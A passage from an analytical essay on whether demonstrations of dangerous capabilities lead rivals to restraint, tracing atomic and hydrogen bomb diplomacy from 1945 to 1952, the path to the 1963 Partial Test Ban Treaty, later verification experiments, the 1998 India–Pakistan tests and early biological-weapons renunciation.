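These models assume that states learn their rivals' true capabilities, but real displays can mislead. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that the leader in a decisive race has a motive to exaggerate, because it would like a close laggard to believe the gap is too wide to close. A laggard that understood this would discount the display and might keep cutting corners.

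States also choose what to reveal, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows and leave voluntary disclosure for future work. If leading states tended to reveal large gaps and hide small ones, a rival could treat silence as a sign that it was close behind. Secrecy would then provide less of the protection that private information offers in a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also do not consider one-sided demonstrations, which probably make up most real ones. After such a demonstration, the observing state knows both states' capabilities, while the demonstrating state knows only its own.

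The models also treat the rivals as more alike than they are. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives both firms the same profits and view of the hazard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to artificial general intelligence, has both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate. In RAND's model, incentives favour acceleration and choices depend on the benefits and risks that states perceive, but two governments can perceive the same event very differently.

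Disagreement about the hazard could prevent pacing even if each side could see everything the other was doing. In the example above, with cut-offs of 10% and 20%, suppose one side puts the hazard at 15% a year and the other at 5%. The sceptical side expects to gain from a race even if its rival joins in at once, so it will not hold back, and the worried side has no reason to hold back alone. A demonstration that raised the sceptical side's estimate to 11% would make pacing possible, even though the two sides would still disagree, as long as each could detect a breach by the other within about six months.

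## What the first atomic bombs did to the chances of agreement, 1945 to 1952

No state has given a rival a more powerful demonstration than the atomic bomb. In August 1945 only the United States had the weapon. When it exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, it still had no agreement with the Soviet Union to limit atomic or hydrogen bombs. This seems to support pessimists about demonstrations, though the Soviet Union might have raced anyway. It had spies in the Manhattan Project, had started its own bomb project during the war and mistrusted its allies before Hiroshima. The order of events gives some idea of how much the demonstration contributed to the failure to agree.

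### From Potsdam to the Soviet crash programme

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual destructive force. By his own account, which Sarah Pruitt quotes on History.com, he "casually mentioned" it. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Truman offered no details and no proposal. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the main thing he could learn from the exchange was how little his ally wanted to share. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, had warned in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that secrecy could drive Russia to "extraordinary efforts" of its own in secret.

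Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan* reports that Soviet leaders knew about the American work, which their spies had followed, but had not fully understood how destructive the weapon would be until Hiroshima. News of the bombing shocked them, although Soviet newspapers covered it briefly and dryly.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order that the Wilson Center has published in English as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). It put a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, in charge of all work on uranium, from foreign mines to building a bomb. The committee had its own budget, and outsiders could not interfere in the project or demand information about it. Stalin also told Beria to gather more foreign intelligence. According to PBS, Beria received secret details of the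 American plutonium bomb from a spy at the Los Alamos laboratory in October, and in November the Soviet Union secretly obtained exclusive rights to Czechoslovakia's uranium. The historian David Holloway describes the project after August as a crash programme.

Espionage alone does not explain the timing, because the spies were reporting well before the crash programme began. The end of the war is a better alternative explanation, since Japan announced its surrender five days before Stalin signed the order, and peace freed people and money for other work. Espionage and the demonstration also reinforced each other. Spies could supply a design, but the explosion over Nagasaki proved that it worked, and Beria later insisted that the first Soviet test use a copy of that bomb.

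*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Hiroshima and Nagasaki sped up the Soviet bomb project and led Britain to restart its own. Britain was an American ally, so fear of the United States was not the only reason to want a bomb. Most likely, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, and the demonstration made doing so much more urgent.

### Stimson's offer

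Three weeks after Stalin's order, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed a direct approach to Moscow in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). In July he had doubted that America could safely share its discovery until the Soviet Union gave its citizens more freedom, and had wondered how to use the American lead to secure that freedom. By September he thought demanding it would only cause resentment.

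Stimson predicted "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" unless the United States invited the Soviet Union into a partnership, and he mentioned evidence that Soviet work on a bomb might already have begun. He thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build one than whether it would be a willing partner by then. He feared that if American diplomats kept negotiating other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would become more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb.

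Stimson suggested that the United States stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It could also lock away the bombs it had if all three countries agreed not to use one without the consent of the other two. He wanted the United States itself to make the offer to Moscow, because he expected Soviet leaders to ignore a proposal from a conference of many small countries. The memorandum did not explain how anyone would check that Soviet work had stopped. Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, but he thought the alternative was riskier.

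The Cabinet discussed Stimson's idea on 21 September, his last day in office. According to OSTI, the discussion turned to sharing information about the bomb, which was not the core of his plan. Navy Secretary James Forrestal called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Robert Patterson supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but Truman never fully committed himself.

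Nobody made Stalin this offer, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted it. The episode does show that a demonstration also affects the country that gives it. After Hiroshima, Americans knew how powerful the bomb was, and they did not want to bargain it away.

### Who should disarm first

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, led a committee to prepare an American proposal. Robert Oppenheimer was one of its consultants. The committee's report of March 1946 proposed an international authority to manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation to keep countries honest, without immediate punishment for violations.

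Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a tougher version on 14 June. He added specific penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto, according to a history from Y-12, a Tennessee plant that enriched uranium. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on possessing, producing or using atomic weapons. Only the United States had any, so it would have had to disarm first.

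Both plans raised the power shift problem again. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened up its territory and stopped its project while America still had bombs. If Washington then found a reason not to disarm, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and its progress towards a weapon. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have destroyed its bombs before it could check what Soviet scientists were doing. OSTI's *International Control* reports that Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because American soldiers were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

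Soviet records from that autumn show some movement toward accepting inspection. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that the delegation's position was weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. In November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

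In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway doubts that Soviet leaders thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb and wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so a reasonable-sounding counterproposal was useful to him. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin was unlikely to accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly.

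American officials were hardly more hopeful. Their factories kept producing uranium, plutonium and bombs throughout the talks, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that the administration had given up on international control by mid-1946, about when Baruch presented his plan. On 31 December the commission approved his proposals by ten votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining. Moscow could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote effectively ended the effort. As a review in The New York Review of Books pointed out, nobody seriously considered a more modest deal that would have let the Soviet Union make bombs but limited the number and use of both sides' weapons.

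### Bikini

In July 1946, during the UN talks, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The navy wanted to know whether its ships could survive an atomic attack (National Security Archive, 2016). Truman had postponed the first test from May to July to avoid a clash with the talks. Some of his advisers saw diplomatic value in the tests. James Conant, the president of Harvard, argued that the Russians were more likely to agree to effective control if America stayed strong and kept making bombs.

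The American government invited two observers from each of the other countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union. *The Franck Report* had proposed a similar display before foreign witnesses. But the invitation showed no restraint, because America had already destroyed two cities and was testing a weapon it meant to keep.

The first bomb missed its target by around half a kilometre. Five ships sank, and the journalists watching from 20 miles away were disappointed. So were the two Soviet observers, according to the report they sent home. One of them, Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet project, told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets", but that they were not afraid. TIME reported that he announced on landing in San Francisco that his country was preparing its own test and would very likely invite foreign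 observers. The American scientist suspected he was bluffing.

Just after the two men watched an atomic explosion, an American official on the observers' ship asked them what was wrong with Baruch's plan. They replied that it left the United States too powerful. When reminded that America had promised to destroy its bombs, they said, "But we don't believe you." Seeing the explosion had not made that promise more credible to them.

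Soviet commentary treated the tests as a threat. A 1946 newspaper report reproduced in *Operation Crossroads* quotes a commentator named Lemin, who called them "atomic diplomacy" and "a stimulus to an armaments race". The tests probably did not change Soviet policy much, though. When they began, Stalin's crash programme was almost a year old and Gromyko had already made his counterproposal. The tests were most clearly useful to Moscow in August 1949, when Beria reportedly telephoned Mikhail Meshcheryakov, the other observer at Bikini, after the first Soviet test to ask whether it had looked like the American one.

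The second Bikini test was more frightening, at least to Americans. The bomb exploded underwater and drenched the target fleet in radioactive water. Even after four days, inspectors could not safely spend any useful time on ships near the centre. The military's evaluation board reported that the ships had become "radioactive stoves". The board still urged the government to keep making bombs as long as anyone could use them against America, although a danger that no wall or armour would keep out could have led it towards Stimson's view. In its final report, which the authorities kept secret until 1975, the board also wanted Congress to define when a president could attack a country that was still building atomic weapons.

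### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States was the one reacting to a rival's bomb. The Soviet Union had not announced the test, but American monitoring detected it, and Truman told the public on 23 September. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, called for "a quantum jump", by which he meant an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which had no obvious upper limit to its power. Edward Teller and other physicists joined him.

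The commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, unanimously hoped to avoid developing the hydrogen bomb. The majority wanted America to renounce it outright. The minority, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted America to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. They thought a test by another power would probably be detectable even without inspectors.

McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, could not see why the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint, and the majority never gave him solid reasons to think it would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a hydrogen bomb in Soviet hands alone would be "intolerable". Truman met his advisers for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build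 the weapon, and when everyone nodded he said, "we have no choice."

Truman's reasoning left out the possibility that neither side would build, as the British railway memorandum of 1903 had. Bundy found no evidence that anyone told Truman about Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge. The pledge answered the objection to the majority's advice, because America would have held back only if the Soviet Union did too. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, and blamed secrecy, personal feuds and narrow staff work for the lack of a third.

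The day after announcing the decision, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The historians Galison and Bernstein conclude that fear of what Fuchs had revealed helped lead Truman to order preparations for production in March, before anyone knew whether the weapon would work. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have helped the Soviets much, because the Americans had known so little about the weapon in 1946.

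The public was more interested in an agreement than the government was. A poll that March found 68% in favour of seeking international control before going ahead with the bomb, and 23% against. But more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. As in a stag hunt, many people preferred joint restraint but did not count on the other side to cooperate.

Bundy, writing in 1982, did not know when Stalin decided to build a hydrogen bomb, but found no sign that he hesitated. Soviet scientists knew of the idea from their own work, from Fuchs and from American public statements. Soviet decrees published since the 1990s show that the government ordered preliminary work in 1948 and the bomb itself on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have hastened the second order, but it did not start the Soviet effort.

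### The test that nobody postponed

In 1952 the State Department asked a panel under Oppenheimer to advise on disarmament. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Vannevar Bush suggested telling the Soviet Union that America would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. A test would reveal that the promise had been broken, so no inspector would have to enter Soviet territory. Bush offered this only as an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that a deal without inspection would weaken America's claim that inspection had to come first. Allen Dulles of the CIA suggested that each country invite the other to its next atomic test.

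The panel then advised against the first hydrogen test, and Bush took the case as far as Acheson. Bundy judged that by then the project had too much technical and political support to stop. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, wanted only to delay the test until after the November presidential election. *Weekly Document Bethe Argues Against Mike Test 1952* (2012) quotes him as saying that a delay of a few weeks would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the programme. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the vote.

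The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device less than a year later, in 1953. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that American hydrogen bomb tests spurred other nuclear powers and gave them essential information for copying the weapon. But the Soviet device used a different design from the American one and had been in development for years, so any information the tests revealed could have helped only with later bombs.

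The physicist Herbert York, whose later comparison of the two programmes Bundy used, concluded that America could safely have waited to develop a thermonuclear weapon. Even if it had started only after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to build an equivalent weapon, and in the meantime it had far more ordinary atomic bombs. A broken promise would therefore have done America little military harm, which made this a good case in which to take that risk. Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to make a breakthrough after America held back alone.

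### What a sole possessor could gain from a display

Historians are most pessimistic about the chances of agreement in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe call that year's failure "overdetermined", because the American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, very different expectations and a mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give the bomb itself a larger role. They argue that it pushed the two countries apart because only complete cooperation could have made them safe, and neither was ready for that.

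Opinion is less settled on whether a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb was missed. Bundy believed that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed", though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been the secretary of Oppenheimer's panel. Barton Bernstein, Galison's co-author, asked in the title of an article whether 1952 was "a missed opportunity to stop the H-bomb". It seems right to leave the question open. The evidence suggests that Stalin wanted the weapon, but a test ban would have required much less of him than Baruch's plan did, and America would have lost little by proposing one.

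In 1946 the United States, which already had the atomic bomb, was asking the Soviet Union to give up hope of getting one. A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have stopped both countries before either had the weapon. This difference matters more than how frightening the demonstrations were. Soviet leaders were already convinced that the atomic bomb worked and that it was terrible, but another explosion could not give them the reason they needed to believe that America would give it up.

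Stopping bomb production during the talks, as Stimson's plan might have done, would at least have required America to give something up, which would have been evidence of good faith. America followed Conant's advice and kept producing. Stalin might have seen a halt as a chance to catch up, so the failure of Conant's approach does not prove that Stimson's would have worked. But that failure is evidence against the idea that the only country with a weapon can frighten a capable rival into accepting second place. The Soviet Union had the scientists and stolen designs to make its own bomb, soon had the uranium, and built one in four years.

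## Why limits on nuclear testing came after fallout and the Cuban missile crisis

Six years after the first hydrogen test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, then resumed. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. *Looking Back* (Wittner) calls it the world's first formal nuclear arms control agreement. The treaty came nine years after fallout from an American test alarmed much of the world, and nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, so it looks like good evidence that frightening events lead to restraint.

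### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Its yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners had expected 6 megatons according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 8 according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

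The Castle Bravo explosion turned some ten million tons of sand, coral and water into a radioactive cloud 100 miles wide, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. Fallout reached the people of nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew later died. The authorities evacuated more than 230 people, and one atoll, Rongelap, became uninhabitable.

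The United States accidentally poisoned Japanese fishermen when it tested a hydrogen bomb. The accident showed that such weapons could harm people in countries that were at peace and had no part in the arms race. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told his parliament that the tests might already have served their only useful purpose, exposing the horror of the weapon. The UN's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) reproduces his statement. He proposed a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if an end to making and stockpiling bombs had to wait. Unlike the Baruch Plan, which had tried to settle everything at once, his proposal would have left both sides with the weapons they had. He did not rely on fear to bring this about, saying that "fear and dread do not lead to constructive thought".

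A test ban also looked easy to check, because scientists could detect nuclear explosions from far away. Vannevar Bush had seen this advantage in 1952. In February 1955, the politician John Strachey called a ban "self-policing" in Britain's House of Commons, using Robert Oppenheimer's term (Hansard, 1955).

Neither superpower stopped testing, and the number of nuclear tests worldwide rose from 16 in 1954 to 116 in 1958, according to *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000). The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout harmed health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. President Eisenhower was more worried about America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. Fallout seems to have affected American policy mainly by angering allies, neutral countries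 and voters, which took four years.

### The moratorium

Eisenhower's scientific advisers changed the argument over a test ban in 1958. He had given them a larger role after Sputnik, so the launch strengthened some supporters of a ban even as it helped to speed up missile production. In March a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that inspectors and monitoring stations could verify a ban, except for small explosions. The panel also expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would help to preserve that lead.

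A few days later the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests. American officials suspected that the Soviets saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests. They considered air samples, sound, radio signals and seismic waves (vibrations that travel through the ground). They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection.

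The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October, then stopped in November.

Talks on a permanent ban soon ran into trouble. In January 1959 the United States announced that data from its latest underground tests made explosions look much harder to tell from earthquakes. Soviet negotiators called this a diversion. Burr and Montford report that the Soviet side was right to challenge the figures, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

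By the spring of 1960 the two sides were nevertheless close to a deal that would have banned all but small underground tests and suspended those for a time. The leaders might have settled the remaining points at their summit, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

### The tests of 1961

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. Two days later President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan offered a ban on atmospheric tests with no international inspectors. Khrushchev rejected it. After the third Soviet explosion Kennedy ordered underground tests and later asked, "What choice did we have?" Truman had said much the same about the hydrogen bomb.

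On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful in history. The test was a deliberate display. Khrushchev had announced it in advance, and he went ahead even though the UN General Assembly had asked him to call it off. The US State Department called the planned test "nuclear blackmail".

There is little sign that the 50-megaton explosion encouraged restraint in the United States. Edward Teller and his associates told the Air Force that it had "reawakened interest in high-yield testing", and suggested considering weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. Nothing came of that idea, but in April 1962 the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere. Countries carried out 178 nuclear tests that year, more than in any other. The 50-megaton bomb was probably not the main cause of this testing, since American weapons laboratories had asked for atmospheric tests before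 it exploded.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and for several days the two countries seemed close to nuclear war. Khrushchev then agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. The crisis showed both leaders how they might come to use the nuclear weapons they already had, although it did not demonstrate a new one.

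Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev over the following months. Khrushchev told Cousins that he had asked his military advisers whether they could be sure that standing firm would not kill 500 million people. They looked at him, he said, as though he were out of his mind. Khrushchev had reason to present himself as sensible, but his actions are some evidence that he was sincere. On 19 December he wrote to Kennedy that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle "a far simpler question", nuclear testing, and offered to allow a few inspections.

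Western leaders made the same connection. In a letter in April 1963, Kennedy and Macmillan reminded Khrushchev that they had promised the previous October to make new efforts on disarmament (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

In *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, the political scientist Michael Cohen (2015) argues that new nuclear powers are more prone to conflict at first, and that experiencing fear in a nuclear crisis has a lasting moderating effect on them. He points out that Soviet challenges over Berlin and Cuba had declined substantially by 1963. But a leader who has become more careful about provoking a war may still want better weapons.

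The crisis had its clearest effect on communications. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reports that it showed the leaders needed a way to reach each other quickly. The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, and the two governments signed an agreement to set one up on 20 June 1963. The hotline was easy to agree on partly because neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

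### Two inspections or twenty

After the crisis, the two governments first tried to ban all tests. Underground tests made this difficult because a small one can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer and may release no debris. The United States wanted the right to inspect some of the places where suspicious tremors had occurred.

In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in reply to an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the proposal in November 1961, so when Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962, he was returning to an old position.

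Khrushchev thought he was accepting American terms, because he believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections might be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, which was already a reduction from a range of 12 to 20. Wittner reports that Khrushchev had by then persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, and felt betrayed. The United States lowered its demand to seven, and Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

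The number of inspections mattered because inspectors could visit only a sample of the unidentified tremors. The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of those in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Twenty visits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one test, seven visits 53% and three visits 27%. If better instruments then identified most of the earthquakes, leaving 46 unidentified tremors including the ten tests, three visits would have the same 53% chance that seven had before.

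Detection did improve in this way. In July 1965 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) judged that three inspections a year would now be as good as seven had been in 1963. But the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of inspections after signing the treaty. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also still had an objection that no quota could meet: if instruments missed a test altogether, nobody would know to ask for an inspection.

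Seismology was one obstacle, and Soviet objections to inspection were another. Khrushchev said the inspectors would be spies, and he had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later gave another reason in his memoirs, admitting that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Verification can require a state that is behind to reveal how far behind it is, which it may be especially unwilling to show a rival.

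### A treaty without inspectors

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban that left out underground tests. He had rejected similar Western offers, including one made less than two months before the missile crisis. This time the negotiators reached agreement in ten days. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without entering the other's territory, so inspections were no longer in dispute.

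Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty acceptable to the American military. If the Joint Chiefs had testified against it, the Senate would probably have rejected it. They supported it on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

The table shows what happened next, using numbers calculated from Bergkvist and Ferm's annual figures. It includes the two bombs dropped on Japan. "In the open" means in the atmosphere or under water.

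| Country | In the open, 1945–62 | Underground, 1945–62 | In the open, 1963–98 | Underground, 1963–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 213 | 89 | 4 | 726 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| All others | 25 | 4 | 69 | 207 |
| World | 457 | 95 | 73 | 1,427 |

The United States set off about 17 nuclear explosions a year before 1963 and 24 a year from then until its last test in 1992. The Soviet rate rose from about 16 a year to 18. No later year came near the 1962 record, but the treaty did not end the competition. Burr and Montford think it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

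The Partial Test Ban Treaty did far more to reduce fallout. Of the 73 open-air tests after 1962, four were American, all in 1963, and the other 69 were French and Chinese. Some radioactivity still escaped from underground tests. Between 1966 and 1990, Swedish scientists detected leaks from six Soviet and two American tests, and about 40 tests at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan reportedly leaked large amounts.

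Both governments also wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, a motive that had little to do with fear of each other. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China. Soviet leaders feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and were quarrelling bitterly with Beijing. A test ban was expected to make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons while the two leading powers kept their arsenals. China ignored the ban and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

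### Measuring each other's bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in treaties of 1974 and 1976 to keep underground explosions below 150 kilotons, but both treaties went unratified for more than a decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, three successive American administrations maintained that distant instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit.

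In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada on 17 August and then in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. Scientists could then compare such measurements with estimates made from a distance. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons.

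In 1990 the two governments added new verification rules to both treaties, which then came into force. The experiment deliberately demonstrated a way to measure bombs, and it did not need to frighten either side. It also followed an improvement in relations. The Los Angeles Times reported that Moscow had dropped its political objections before the experiment began.

### India and Pakistan

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests before the end of the month. India then declared a moratorium on testing, and Pakistan promised to observe one as long as India did. In February 1999 their prime ministers met in Lahore, Pakistan. In the *Lahore Declaration* (NTI, 1999), they recognised that nuclear weapons added to their responsibility to avoid conflict. An accompanying memorandum repeated the moratorium and provided for advance notice of missile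 tests and warnings of nuclear accidents, according to the PA-X Peace Agreements Database's *The Lahore Declaration (and Joint Statement)*.

The moratorium was a real limit, though an easy one to accept so soon after both countries had tested. The promise to avoid conflict lasted only a few months. That spring Pakistani soldiers and militants occupied positions around Kargil, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought a war there until July. Gateway House's *Lahore Declaration* notes that Pakistan's military chiefs, led by Pervez Musharraf, had boycotted the Lahore event, so the prime minister's signature evidently did not mean that the army agreed.

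Cohen argues in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* that nuclear weapons often embolden a state at first, and that it becomes more moderate as its leaders learn the dangers. Pakistan is one of his main cases, and the Kargil war fits the first half of this pattern. The war also shows that two rivals can each prove they have the bomb, acknowledge the danger in writing and still go to war within months.

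### Which cause mattered most?

By July 1963 fallout had harmed both superpowers, and they had narrowly avoided disaster over Cuba. They also had roughly comparable weapons and a way to verify a partial ban. The treaty alone cannot show which of these factors mattered most, but comparing it with other attempts helps.

The best comparison is with the underground ban that the same governments failed to agree on that summer. They had been through the same crisis and the balance of power was the same, so neither can explain why one ban succeeded and the other failed, but differences in fallout and verification could. The effects of these two are hard to separate because the debris that contaminated other countries' food also gave those countries' laboratories evidence of a test. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests suggests that verification matters even without much shared harm, since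 those tests released little fallout. However, relations and verification improved together in that case.

The effect of the missile crisis is harder to isolate. Khrushchev refused a partial ban in August 1962 and proposed one in July 1963, although verifying such a ban was equally easy on both dates. The crisis occurred between those dates, but so did a worsening quarrel with China and the failure to agree on a complete ban. Both sides had also just carried out a record number of tests, so they may have been more willing to stop. The 1958 moratorium shows that rivals can stop testing without a near-disaster, though it did not last. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager to sign a treaty but had less influence on its terms.

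The two sides agreed to limit testing even though their arsenals were unequal. In the early 1960s the United States had more advanced warheads and far more long-range missiles, and its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, supported a test ban partly because it would help to keep that lead. Khrushchev nevertheless said in private that the two countries were "substantially equal in our ability to damage each other". Both countries now had nuclear weapons, unlike in 1946, and each could resume testing if the other cheated. A test ban was therefore much less risky for Moscow than the Baruch Plan had been, but so much else had changed since 1946 that we cannot tell from the comparison how much this mattered.

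## What followed when secret biological weapons programmes were exposed

Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant even from the inside. Governments therefore learned about each other's biological programmes mainly from accidents, spies and defectors. After 1969 the United States gave up its programme, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, which was later exposed, and Iraq admitted to one it had denied for four years. None of these events led to a permanent system of inspection.

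### Nixon's renunciation

In the 1960s American forces secretly tested biological weapons, including over the Pacific, and found that they could kill on a vast scale. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon nevertheless announced that the United States would give them up. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the US government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other work.

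One argument for renouncing biological weapons was that America had more to lose than to gain by proving that they worked. It already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford to match. Biological weapons were much cheaper, so poor countries might invest in them if they saw the United States doing so. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, put this case to Nixon's administration. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and considers Nixon's announcement an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking that biological weapons were not worth having.

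If so, the announcement was the opposite of a deliberate display, because the government had strong evidence of a dangerous capability and encouraged others to underrate it. It had other motives too. Critics at home and abroad were attacking its use of herbicides in Vietnam, and the State Department's Office of the Historian reports that Nixon's decision was meant to help win Senate approval for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

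The message was unlikely to mislead Moscow, which had started its own programme in 1928 and knew about the Pacific tests. The renunciation was also a fairly weak signal of American intentions. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its scientists still knew how to make biological weapons, and it continued research on defences against them. Soviet officials could reasonably think that the United States had given up little or could quickly start again.

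### The treaty and the Soviet expansion

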